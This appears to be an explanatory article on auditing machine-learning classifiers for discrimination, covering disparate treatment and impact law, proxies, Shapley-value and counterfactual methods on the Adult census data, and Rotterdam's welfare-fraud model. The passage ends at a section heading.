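# Auditing machine-learning models for bias with interpretability tools: protected attributes, feature interactions and fairness-aware training

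## Bias, protected attributes and explanation methods

Auditing a machine-learning model for bias means finding out whether its decisions disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or sex and, if so, how. A machine-learning model is a program that an algorithm fits to past examples, instead of a set of rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate, and employers to sort job applicants. Many of these models have thousands or millions of numerical settings, and auditors learn very little from reading them. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which are techniques for identifying the inputs or internal features that produced a model's output, and auditors now use them to investigate discrimination.

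Most of the models at issue are classifiers. A classifier takes a record about a person and assigns the person to a category, such as "likely to repay" or "likely to default". Usually it computes a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. The entries in the record (income, age, postcode) are the model's features. During training, the algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. The model can pick up any correlation that improves the match, even one that nobody would defend as a reason for the decision.

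A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law forbids or restricts as a basis for treating people differently. The list varies by statute. In the United States, employment law covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers age and income from public assistance, while the Fair Housing Act covers the same first five attributes plus disability and having children under 18 in the household.

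### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The first kind in US law, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute or a close proxy for it. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the employment statute that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, sex or another listed attribute. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted "because of" to mean but-for causation, under which a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Title VII also contains a looser standard, under which a claimant need only show that the attribute was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed.

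Disparate treatment does not require hostility. Courts long equated it with intentional discrimination. *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* criticises this approach and proposes that courts ask the factual question of whether the outcome would have differed but for the person's protected status. This test suits a model better because a model has no intentions.

Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral rule is unlawful if it burdens a protected group more and either lacks a justification or has a less harmful substitute. A disparity alone therefore doesn't prove a violation. The doctrine dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co., and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. It remains there, although federal agencies have turned against it, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). *Fair Lending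 Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) sets out the inquiry in three steps. It was written by Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm that two advocacy groups and the online lender Upstart appointed to examine Upstart's credit model. An auditor first asks whether the practice disadvantages a protected group to a material degree, then whether it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting repayment. If it does, the auditor looks for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity. If one exists, the lender may not keep the original practice.

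Relman Colfax call the two kinds of discrimination "separate risks", and a model can show either one without the other. A hiring tool that takes applicants' sex as an input might turn down women for warehouse jobs and men for reception jobs, in equal numbers. The overall hiring rates of men and women would match, but the tool would still have rejected people because of their sex. A lender might apply a single credit-score cut-off to everyone and hold no information on race. It would treat nobody differently because of race, but if fewer Black applicants reach the cut-off and a different rule would predict repayment equally well, the lender has a disparate impact problem.

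Correcting disparate impact can also lead to intentional discrimination. An employer who lowers a test's pass mark for the group with the lower pass rate reduces the disparate impact, but Title VII expressly forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. An employer can defend against a disparate impact claim by showing business necessity, but the statute rules out that defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

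### Proxies

The difference in defences matters most for proxies. A proxy is a permitted variable that is useful to the model wholly or largely because it correlates with a protected attribute. The legal scholar Anya Prince gives an example from car insurance in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Shopping at a men's clothing store might predict accident claims because the shoppers are mostly men and, in the example, sex is what predicts the claims. One way to recognise a proxy is to check whether it still predicts the outcome within each group. If store visits predict claims neither among men nor among women, they are useful to the insurer only because they indicate the customer's sex. Income is harder to classify because it correlates with race in the United States but may also help to predict repayment among borrowers of the same race.

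Zip codes, personality tests and résumé keywords are other possible stand-ins for race, disability and gender, according to *On Explaining Unfairness*, a survey by Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024). There is no agreed test for when correlation is enough to make a feature a proxy, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes the definition of a racial proxy as "far from obvious".

Lawyers also disagree about whether proxy discrimination is disparate impact or disparate treatment. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, class it as an especially harmful form of disparate impact, which makes harm to the group part of the definition. Relman Colfax tre
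 a close proxy as disparate treatment, and add that a model can contain one without producing disproportionate harm. A company could try to justify its proxy as a business necessity under the first view, but not under the second.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) draws the most useful distinction for an auditor, between proxy capacity and proxy use. The paper deals with direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment, and would require a claimant to show both. Roughly, a variable has proxy capacity if it can stand in for the protected attribute, which an auditor can investigate from data about people without examining the model. Proxy use means that the model's decisions rely on the variable in that role. Explanation methods are mainly relevant to proxy use.

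### A worked example with two groups

Auditors normally begin with group figures, which do not always agree. Suppose a welfare office uses a classifier to choose which applications to investigate for mistakes or fraud. Group A and group B each submit 100 applications. Twenty of group A's applications and 40 of group B's contain a real problem. A confusion matrix for each group counts applications by the model's decision and by whether they contain a problem. The "positive" decision here is a flag, which is bad for the applicant, so a false positive is an application that the office investigates even though nothing is wrong with it.

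| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem present, flagged (true positive) | 12 | 23 |
| Problem present, cleared (false negative) | 8 | 17 |
| No problem, flagged (false positive) | 8 | 9 |
| No problem, cleared (true negative) | 72 | 51 |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Here the favourable decision is clearance. The model clears 80% of group A and 68% of group B, so it misses parity by 12 percentage points.

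The adverse impact ratio (AIR) divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the comparison group's rate. Here it is 68/80, or 0.85. The model passes under the EEOC's "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which sets the threshold at 0.80. It fails under the 0.90 threshold that Relman Colfax applied to Upstart's approvals and that, in their experience, many financial institutions use internally. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. Counting flags instead of clearances for the same decisions gives 32/20, or 1.6.

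The false positive rate is the share of applicants with nothing wrong whom the model flags. It is 10% in group A (8 of 80) and 15% in group B (9 of 60), so an applicant with nothing wrong is 50% more likely to be investigated if they belong to group B.

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged applicants who had nothing wrong. It is 40% in group A (8 of 20) and 28% in group B (9 of 32). By this measure group A is worse off, because a larger share of its flags are unfounded. Both calculations use the same 8 and 9 false positives but divide them by different totals.

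Better tuning would not remove the conflict. Suppose the office improves the model until it flags 60% of the problem applications and 10% of the clean ones in both groups. These equal rates satisfy a condition known as equalized odds. In group A the model makes 12 correct flags and 8 wrong ones, as before. In group B it makes 24 correct flags and 6 wrong ones. The false discovery rate is now 40% in group A and 20% in group B, and the office still flags 30 people from B against 20 from A. These gaps remain because the groups have different base rates, the share of applications that contain a problem. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, credits the general result to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova: when base rates differ, no model can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity (equal reliability of its predictions across groups),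 except in highly restrictive cases, such as a model that makes no mistakes. Outside such cases, users of a model have to decide which error matters more.

With groups this small, the gaps might also be due to chance. For approval rates, Relman Colfax used a common test that counts a disparity as statistically significant if it exceeds two standard deviations. The 12-point gap in clearance rates is about 1.9 standard deviations, slightly below that threshold. With 1,000 applicants per group, the same percentages would give a gap of about 6 standard deviations. The false discovery rates are even less certain, because group A's is based on only 20 flagged people. Ferrara notes that this problem gets worse when auditors split the population by several attributes at once, for instance into older women of one ethnic background. Fixed thresholds then produce false alarms about small groups and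 miss real disparities in large ones.

### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Even a large and certain gap can have several explanations. The welfare office's model might take group membership as an input and add points for belonging to group B. It might instead give weight to irregular earnings, which are more common in group B and do lead to honest mistakes on the forms. The records themselves might also be skewed. If investigators used to search group B's files more thoroughly, they found more problems there, and the figure of 40 partly reflects that extra scrutiny. The confusion matrix would then be distorted too, because the auditor takes "the truth" from the same records. The first explanation involves an unlawful input, the second a variable that may be justified, and the third a fault in the data. Each calls for a different remedy, but the auditor can't tell them apart from the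 matrices, which look the same in all three cases.

Equal approval rates are not enough to show that a model is fair. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group because of one feature and penalises it because of another, so that the two effects cancel and approval rates come out equal. Ferrara proposes comparing explanations instead of outcomes. An auditor computes how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a second classifier to guess the person's group from those contributions alone. If it guesses better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently. This is a demanding standard, because a model that used only income would fail it wherever incomes differ between the groups, even though it applied the same rule to everyone. The test does detect differences that equal approval rates conceal, but a lawyer would still have to ask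 whether any of them amounts to disparate treatment.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness, prevents the most direct form of disparate treatment but does not remove proxies. The insurer in Prince's example could drop sex from its records and still use the clothing store as a proxy. An auditor who checks the remaining variables one at a time can still miss proxies, because features that are harmless individually can act as a proxy together. Deletion also does not rule out disparate impact, because that doctrine applies to neutral rules.

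It can also make the audit harder. Every figure in the worked example depends on knowing each applicant's group. Creditors outside the mortgage market usually have no data on applicants' race or sex, so Relman Colfax had to use estimates. To find out whether its model discriminates, an organisation may need to collect or estimate the protected attribute while keeping it out of the model.

### The families of explanation method

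Explanation methods differ in what they reveal and in how much of the model an auditor must be able to access. The least demanding methods need only query access, which lets the auditor submit a record and see the result. Others need the training data, the model file, or the internal calculations of a neural network. Fragkathoulas and colleagues also distinguish local explanations, which concern a decision about one person, from global ones, which describe the model's overall behaviour. A rejected applicant will usually want a local explanation, while a regulator will usually want a global one.

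A **feature attribution** gives each input a number for its contribution to an output, such as points added for a long employment record or subtracted for a recent missed payment. The best-known version is the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over all the orders in which inputs can be revealed. SHAP is the software commonly used to compute it. An auditor can do this by querying the model and supplying a sample of records, usually from the training data. The software draws values from that sample for the inputs not yet revealed. Faster versions work directly from the model file or use gradients, which measure how far the output moves when an input shifts slightly. A large number for sex would be strong evidence that the model uses sex, but because a large number for postcode shows only that the model uses postcode, the auditor still has to find out what postcode stands for.

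**Surrogate models.** A surrogate is a second, usually simpler model that an auditor fits to imitate or probe the first. The auditor might run 10,000 applications through a complicated classifier, record the decisions, and fit a short decision tree that reproduces most of them. Some surrogates cover the whole model, and others cover only the neighbourhood of a single applicant. The auditor needs only to be able to query the model, or to have a log of past inputs and decisions if the owner refuses further access. The reliability of the audit then depends on fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches what the model does. A tree that agrees with the classifier in 95% of cases can still miss discrimination that occurs in the other 5%.

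**Counterfactual tests.** The auditor changes one fact in a record and reruns the model. If a woman's application fails but succeeds once the entry for sex reads "male", sex was a but-for cause of the refusal, much as in the *Bostock* test. The test requires only the ability to query the model with chosen inputs. Its weakness is that changing the entry for sex leaves the rest of the record the same, including details such as a history of part-time work that the model may be using as a proxy for sex. Counterfactual fairness is a stricter standard, which requires the decision to be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to the other group from the start. To test this, the auditor needs a causal diagram showing which features depend on sex, and people can reasonably disagree about that diagram.

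A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a record that would reverse the model's decision, for example €200 more in monthly income. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe a measure called burden, which is the average size of that change across a group. If rejected women need larger changes on average than rejected men to gain approval, the burden is higher for women. Most of the studies in their survey used counterfactuals, and only a few used Shapley values.

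**Models readable by design.** An organisation can avoid needing a separate explanation by choosing a model that people can read, such as a points-based scorecard or a short decision tree. Another option is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one learned curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, each of which an analyst can plot. The auditor needs the model file and a description of the features. Because the auditor reads the actual rule, there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it, though Fragkathoulas and colleagues warn that such models may lose accuracy on complex data. A readable rule can still contain a proxy. The curve for postcode shows how many points an applicant loses for living in each district, but the auditor needs data about the residents to check whether those points correlate with race.

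**Inspection of internal representations.** Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, turn an input into long lists of numbers and transform them layer by layer. A researcher can record these numbers while the network processes many résumés and train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict the applicants' race from them. A successful probe shows that the network contains information about race, but not that its decisions depend on it. This is the same distinction as between proxy capacity and proxy use. To test whether the decisions depend on the information, the researcher alters the numbers that carry it and checks whether the decisions change. This work requires access to the network's internals and the ability to modify them while it runs. Outsiders have that access when a developer publishes the model's weights, but generally not when a company sells the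 model only as an online service.

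## An income classifier: what a feature attribution says about sex

Much of the research on explaining unfairness uses the same test case, a classifier that predicts whether a person in the United States earns more than $50,000 a year. It is usually trained on the Adult dataset, also called Census Income, which has 48,842 census records that include age, sex, marital status, years of education and weekly working hours. Barach (2026) reports in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* that 30.4% of the men in the data earn more than $50,000, against 10.9% of the women. A classifier trained on these records tends to reproduce the difference. Although the classifier doesn't decide real loan applications, researchers treat a prediction of high income as the favourable decision, equivalent to an approval.

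The most common audit of such a classifier takes a few lines of code. The auditor computes Shapley values for every person, averages their absolute values for each feature, and checks where sex ranks. Because of how Shapley values are defined, a low rank for sex doesn't show that the classifier is fair to women.

### Shapley values and their two versions

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a classifier the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one person's score and the average score. Let v(T) be the score to expect when only the features in the set T are known. With p features in total, the Shapley value of feature j is

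φ(j) = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T that does not contain j. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when j is revealed after the features in T. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before j. The values of all the features add up to the person's score minus the average score, a property called efficiency.

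The formula does not settle how to compute v(T), which requires some assumption about the features that are still unknown. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, distinguish two versions. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from the whole population, whatever the known features are. It breaks the correlations in the data, so it may combine "male" with the working hours of a randomly chosen woman. The observational version draws only on people who match the known features, which keeps the correlations. If R stands for the features not in T, the two definitions are

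interventional: v(T) = E[ f(x_T, X_R) ]

observational: v(T) = E[ f(x_T, X_R) | X_T = x_T ]

The SHAP software uses the interventional version by default, partly because the observational averages are hard to estimate.

In a small example, half the population are men (S = 1) and half are women (S = 0). A second feature, X, which might record full-time work, equals 1 for 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The model does not use sex as an input. It outputs X, so it approves everyone with X = 1. A man with X = 1 scores 1, compared with a population average of 0.5.

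| Features revealed | Interventional v(T) | Observational v(T) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sex only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| X only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two features can be revealed in only two orders, so the Shapley value of sex is the average of two changes in the expected score. In the interventional version, revealing sex first leaves the score at 0.5 and revealing it second leaves it at 1, so the value is 0. In the observational version, revealing sex first raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8, because 80% of men have X = 1. Revealing it second changes nothing, so the value is half of 0.3, or 0.15. This man scores 0.5 above average, and X receives the rest of that difference, which is 0.5 in the interventional version and 0.35 in the observational one.

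The model approves 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6. An auditor who looked only at the attribution for sex would report 0 or 0.15, depending on the version.

Both values are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional 0 means that the model does not use sex, which is relevant to disparate treatment. The observational 0.15 reflects how knowing a person's sex helps predict their score, and it is not proof that the model uses sex. Researchers call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data". Neither value measures the approval gap, which is the starting point for an inquiry into disparate impact.

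### Reading parity off the value for sex

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2019) nevertheless proposes using the attribution to test for demographic parity. It defines a model as satisfying parity if the average absolute SHAP value of the protected attribute is negligible. To decide what counts as negligible, the attribute is shuffled at random across people in the data and the average is recomputed.

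They tried this on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. They had no access to the tool, so they trained a surrogate on published COMPAS records to predict who receives a low-risk score. The average absolute SHAP value was 0.05 for race and 0.01 for shuffled race. Being white raised the predicted chance of a low-risk score, and being African American lowered it. To test equalized odds, they compared the SHAP values of race between white and African American defendants with the same actual outcome. The distance between the two distributions was 0.100 among those who did not reoffend and 0.110 among those who did, compared with about 0.01 for each group when race was shuffled. These figures describe the surrogate, which received race as an input. COMPAS itself could have produced the same scores from other variables that correlate with race.

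The example with S and X shows that the parity test fails for interventional values, since the value for sex is 0 but the gap is 0.6. Observational values would have revealed the gap, but Mougan and colleagues constructed a case in which both versions give zero. A feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and a person's group is the square of that value, either 1 or 4. The model's score is the feature itself. The interventional value of group membership is zero because the model does not use it, and the observational value is zero because the average score is 0 in both groups.

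The scores in group 4 are more spread out, however. If approval requires a score of at least 1.5, the model approves half of group 4 and nobody in group 1. The example is artificial, but the same thing can happen whenever two groups have equal average test scores and an employer hires only the top scorers, since a high cut-off favours the group with the wider spread. Observational values would show the gap here if the auditor computed them for the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, which is a good reason to explain the output that affects people.

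A zero attribution does prove parity in one situation. Mougan and colleagues show that for a linear model with statistically independent features, the protected attribute has zero attribution for everyone exactly when the scores are independent of the group. The features in census data aren't independent, because sex correlates with working hours and marital status.

A large value for sex does not prove a gap in average scores either. Suppose the model from the example adds 0.6 points to every woman's score. Men and women now both average 0.8, but the interventional value of sex is −0.3 for each man and +0.3 for each woman. Jain and colleagues' criterion would indicate a serious breach of parity even though the average scores are equal. The attribution correctly shows that the model uses sex, and a court might well object to the bonus, but it is weaker evidence that outcomes are unequal.

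### Splitting the gap among features

An auditor who knows there is a gap may want to know which features produce it. Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, proposed taking each feature's average Shapley value among men and subtracting its average among women. Because each person's Shapley values add up to their score minus a constant, these differences add up to the gap in average scores.

In the example, the values add up to 0.6, as they should, but the two versions divide that total differently. Interventional values assign all 0.6 to X and nothing to sex, while observational values assign 0.3 to each. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe a variant that replaces v(T) with a fairness measure, so that the values directly measure how much the disparity changes as each feature is added. Lundberg warns in SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* that treating a fairness metric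 as a black box can hide the value judgements behind it. Auditors can use the method to explain a metric they have already chosen, but not to decide which metric to use.

Because the method works with averages one feature at a time, it can miss a disparity entirely. Mougan and colleagues give an example with two features that are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. The model subtracts one from the other, and a person belongs to group A if the two are equal and to group B if they differ. Each feature's Shapley values have the same distribution in both groups, so the method detects no difference. Yet everyone in group A scores 0, and everyone in group B scores 1 or −1. If approval requires a score of 1, half of group B passes and nobody in group A does. Interaction values, which measure the joint effects of features in a model, would not help, because the model only subtracts one feature from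 the other, and the features interact only in determining group membership.

#### Paths instead of features

Another limitation is that a feature can carry the influence of sex by several routes. Sex might affect working hours directly, or it might affect them through marriage. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) divides the gap among such routes. Its method starts from a causal diagram, as a test of counterfactual fairness does, and lists every path along which information about sex can reach the prediction. The Shapley calculation then uses these paths as players instead of the features. To calculate the expected score for a set of paths, the method passes the person's real sex along those paths and a randomly drawn sex along all the others. Regressions fitted to the data predict what each downstream feature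 would then be.

On the Adult data, most of the gap in favourable predictions came from the path from sex through marital status to the prediction, which contributed 0.116. The path through working hours contributed 0.024, and the path through marital status and then working hours added 0.010. A split by feature would have merged those last two figures into a single number for hours. Some paths narrowed the gap, and the largest of these, through marital status and then household relationship, contributed −0.031. When Pan and colleagues removed the dominant path, both the gap and the accuracy fell, which suggests that marital status helps to predict income in these records.

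The path contributions should add up to the whole gap. On the Adult data, the total was off by 7% for a neural network and 10% for a model built from decision trees. An older method that considers only paths leading outwards from sex was off by 23% and 29%. The results also depend on the diagram, which Pan and colleagues took from earlier research. Its arrow from sex to marital status is debatable, because the dataset contains twice as many men as women and part of the link between sex and marriage may come from who was included.

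#### Groups as players

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, apply the Shapley calculation twice, first to groups and then to features. They train a combination of five classifiers on the Adult data using age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. They measure performance by the true positive rate, here the share of high earners whom the model identifies. They divide this rate by 0.5, the rate for a random classifier.

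In the first stage, the players are men and women. With two players the formula becomes short:

φ(men) = ½ [ v(everyone) + v(men) − v(women) ]

The result was 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women, or 64.95% and 35.05% of the total. These percentages reflect a familiar measure, the gap in true positive rate between the two groups. Subtracting the women's value from the men's gives v(men) − v(women), which is 0.482. Multiplying by 0.5 to undo the earlier division gives a gap of about 24 percentage points. If the rates were equal, each group would receive 50%.

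In the second stage they divide each group's value among the features.

| Feature | Men | Women | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 |
| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 |

Age and hours widen the gap, while marital status narrows it. The figure for education is not statistically significant. To check the method, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues adjusted the model's decisions to equalise its error rates, and the group difference fell from 0.482 to 0.047.

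Pan and colleagues found that marital status produced most of the gap in favourable predictions between all men and women in the same census records. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found that it reduced the gap among people who really earn more than $50,000. The two results are compatible because they concern different gaps, and the models and their inputs also differed. An auditor who asks which feature "causes" the disparity therefore has to specify which disparity they mean.

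The results also depend on the rule used to divide credit among the features. The Shapley value belongs to a family of rules with similar mathematical properties, and Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with four others. Age and weekly hours were significant under all five. Under one alternative, the solidarity value, the contribution of marital status shrank to −0.019 and was no longer significant. The team resolved such disagreements by majority vote, but the votes are not independent because one of the five rules is the average of two others.

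### The Equal Treatment Inspector

An auditor can also compare each person's complete list of Shapley values instead of averaging one feature at a time. Ferrara's test, developed with Mougan and colleagues, uses a second classifier to guess each person's group from this list. They call the second classifier the Equal Treatment Inspector. They define equal treatment as statistical independence between a person's group and the list of Shapley values behind their score. The procedure is as follows.

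1. Split the records into three parts and train the model on the first. An auditor who has received a finished model skips the training.
2. Compute Shapley values for everyone in the second part, leaving out the value of the protected attribute itself.
3. Train the inspector on these values to predict each person's group.
4. Measure the inspector's AUC (area under the curve) on the third part. This is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random member of the group it is trained to recognise than to a random member of the other group. Pure guessing gives 0.5.
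5. Test whether the AUC exceeds 0.5 by more than chance would explain. Mougan and colleagues use the Brunner–Munzel test, which compares two sets of scores without assuming that their distributions have the same shape.
6. If it does, look at which features the inspector relies on. When the inspector is a logistic regression, its coefficients show this.

If the lists of Shapley values have the same distribution in both groups, the scores must too, because each score is the sum of its list plus a constant. Equal treatment in this sense therefore guarantees demographic parity, but only if the lists are complete. If the model takes the protected attribute as an input, the second step removes the value that would reveal direct use, so the auditor has to check for that separately.

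Mougan and colleagues first tested the inspector on 10,000 artificial records with three features, of which only the third correlated with the group. When the outcome depended on all three features, the inspector's AUC rose as they strengthened the correlation. When it depended only on the first two, the AUC stayed at about 0.5, because the model had learned not to use the third feature. A classifier trained on the raw features instead of the explanations raised a false alarm in this second case. The third feature had proxy capacity in both cases, but the inspector detected it only in the case where the model used it.

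They then used newer census data from California, with models that predict income, employment, commuting time and whether someone still lives at last year's address. They compared pairs of racial groups instead of men and women. The table shows some of their results next to the AUC of a classifier that used only the model's final scores, which amounts to a test of demographic parity.

| Prediction | Groups compared | AUC from explanations | AUC from scores alone |
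|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Income | Black and Mixed | 0.603 | 0.523 |
| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Same address | Asian and Black | 0.672 | 0.503 |
| Commuting time | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |

With people assigned to groups at random, the inspector's AUC on the income data was 0.501, so the method was not finding patterns in noise. In the last two rows, the final scores carry almost no information about whether a person is Asian or Black, but the explanations do, so a parity audit of the scores would have found nothing.

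It is less clear that the models treated anyone unequally. Even in Mougan and colleagues' example of effects that cancel out, the model adds the same two features for everybody, and the groups differ only in how much each feature contributes to similar totals.

The same doubt applies to the features that the inspector identifies. In the income model, education was the main source of the difference between racial groups, and working hours mattered less. Mougan and colleagues call education a "highly discriminatory proxy", but the inspector does not test whether education predicts income just as well among people of the same race. If it did, education would not be a proxy.

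A reassuringly low AUC can also come from a poor inspector. For one income model, the AUC was 0.821 with a logistic regression as the inspector and 0.634 with a decision tree, so Mougan and colleagues recommend using the inspector that achieves the highest AUC. Switching between interventional and observational values changed the AUC only in the sixth decimal place or beyond. That comparison used only linear models, so it provides little evidence about the tree-based models in the main experiments.

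The test does not require the true outcomes, so *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses it to monitor models already in service. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn who repaid.

### Attribution size and counterfactual tests

An applicant in court would ask whether the decision would have been different but for their sex. A counterfactual test addresses this question more directly than the methods above, none of which identifies the individuals affected. Barach built such a test for automated hiring, using the Adult data in place of job applications. The model was a logistic regression given sex, race, an indicator for being over 40, education, weekly hours and type of employer. A prediction of high income counted as advancing to the next stage. The model's adverse impact ratio for sex was 0.078, meaning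 that women advanced at less than a tenth of the rate of men.

For each applicant, the audit resets the protected attributes to a common baseline, meant to represent the advantaged group, and runs the model again. The change in the score is the counterfactual shift. The audit flags cases where the decision also changes, which happened 8.0% of the time. Only 0.90% of all decisions were rejections that would have become approvals. The other flagged applicants had been approved and would have been rejected at the baseline, which is puzzling if the baseline really represents the advantaged group. The 8.0% is therefore not a count of people who were harmed.

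Barach then checked whether simpler signals could identify the flagged decisions. An earlier version of the system used an attribution ratio, the protected attributes' share of the total size of a decision's attributions. Here, the AUC is the probability that a signal ranks a random flagged decision above a random unflagged one.

| Signal | AUC for finding flagged decisions |
|---|---|
| Size of the counterfactual shift | 0.963 |
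| Closeness of the score to the threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Attribution ratio | 0.265 |

The attribution ratio did worse than guessing. According to Barach, this is because it ignores how close an applicant's score is to the decision threshold. An applicant far below the threshold may owe a large share of their score to sex and race and still be rejected without them. For an applicant near the threshold, a small contribution is enough to change the result.

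The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks, because the flags and the shift come from the same counterfactual test and were bound to agree closely. On the COMPAS data, where race was the only protected attribute, they agreed perfectly. Closeness to the threshold reaches 0.883 without using any information about sex or race. The attribution ratio's failure is more informative, but it is the failure of only one way of summarising attributions. For a linear model, the protected attributes' Shapley values add up to exactly the counterfactual shift if both are measured from the same baseline. The ratio lost this signal because it divides by the total and ignores the threshold.

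Barach's own explanations for individual applicants have a similar weakness. One rejected woman scored 28.1, and her score rose to 66.3 when the audit reset the protected attributes, enough for her to advance. The explanation attributed −9.83 points to sex, −7.16 to age and −4.52 to race, a total of about 21.5 points, but the shift was 38.1. The attributions come from a linear surrogate, while the shift comes from the model itself. The applicant would learn correctly that the protected attributes kept her from advancing, but the breakdown covers only a little more than half of their effect.

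The counterfactual test, like the interventional Shapley value, misses any influence of sex that acts through features the auditor doesn't change. On the census data, that influence was large. Reversing every flagged decision raised the adverse impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race, but both remained well below the four-fifths threshold. The remaining disparity came from education, working hours and type of employer, which the audit had classed as merit and left unchanged.

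## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score: discrimination through combinations of features

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The city pays income support to about 30,000 people and has to re-examine their claims from time to time. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and in a typical year officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

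Most of the methods tried on the census classifier deal with one feature at a time. In Rotterdam, sex alone had a small effect, and the model had no information on ethnicity. But a recipient with several unfavourable characteristics was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk score as one with the opposite characteristics.

### How journalists obtained the model

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked on the audit for nearly two years and published it with the magazine WIRED. The journalists sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe and contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam gave them full access. The city first sent the model's training code, a list of the inputs with their importance, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After months of negotiation, it also sent the trained model file, which the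 journalists could run on any record they chose.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page with a histogram of each input, and the journalists found the individual records behind the histograms in the page's source code. The city confirmed that it had included them by mistake. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, Lighthouse Reports decided to keep them for the analysis and delete them after publication. With the model file alone, the journalists could have scored invented people, but they could not have compared real groups or known which combinations of characteristics occur in practice.

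### The model and its training data

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the text of the WIRED story, reports that the model used 315 inputs, none of which recorded race, ethnicity or place of birth. The inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and about 20 measures of language skills. Another 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. One field recorded only whether the caseworker had written a comment, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as praise.

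The model is a gradient boosting machine made of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts a record using up to nine yes-or-no questions and assigns it a number. The model combines the 500 numbers and rescales the result to give the score. During training, each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. Sam Lavigne's *rotterdam risk scores*, a public web page that runs the real model, displays every tree. One tree assigns 0.0066 to a person who had a first child before the age of 17.5, has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days and has few appointment notes of a certain kind. The page can also write out a score as text, and one such text lists well over a hundred conditions before giving the score of 0.6661. Anyone can follow a single tree, but an auditor could not tell from reading all 500 how much sex or language matters.

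The city trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients, and the labels were the same for deliberate fraud and honest mistakes. Some investigations began with random checks, and others with anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at a particular group, such as all the men in one postcode. The records therefore partly reflect whom the city had chosen to suspect. They included only 52 people under 27, although a representative sample would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input by far, and younger people received higher scores.

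The model was not very accurate either. By the city's own evaluation, it was 50% better at finding violations than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, looked at the same evaluation and called the model's performance "essentially random guessing".

### Changing one feature

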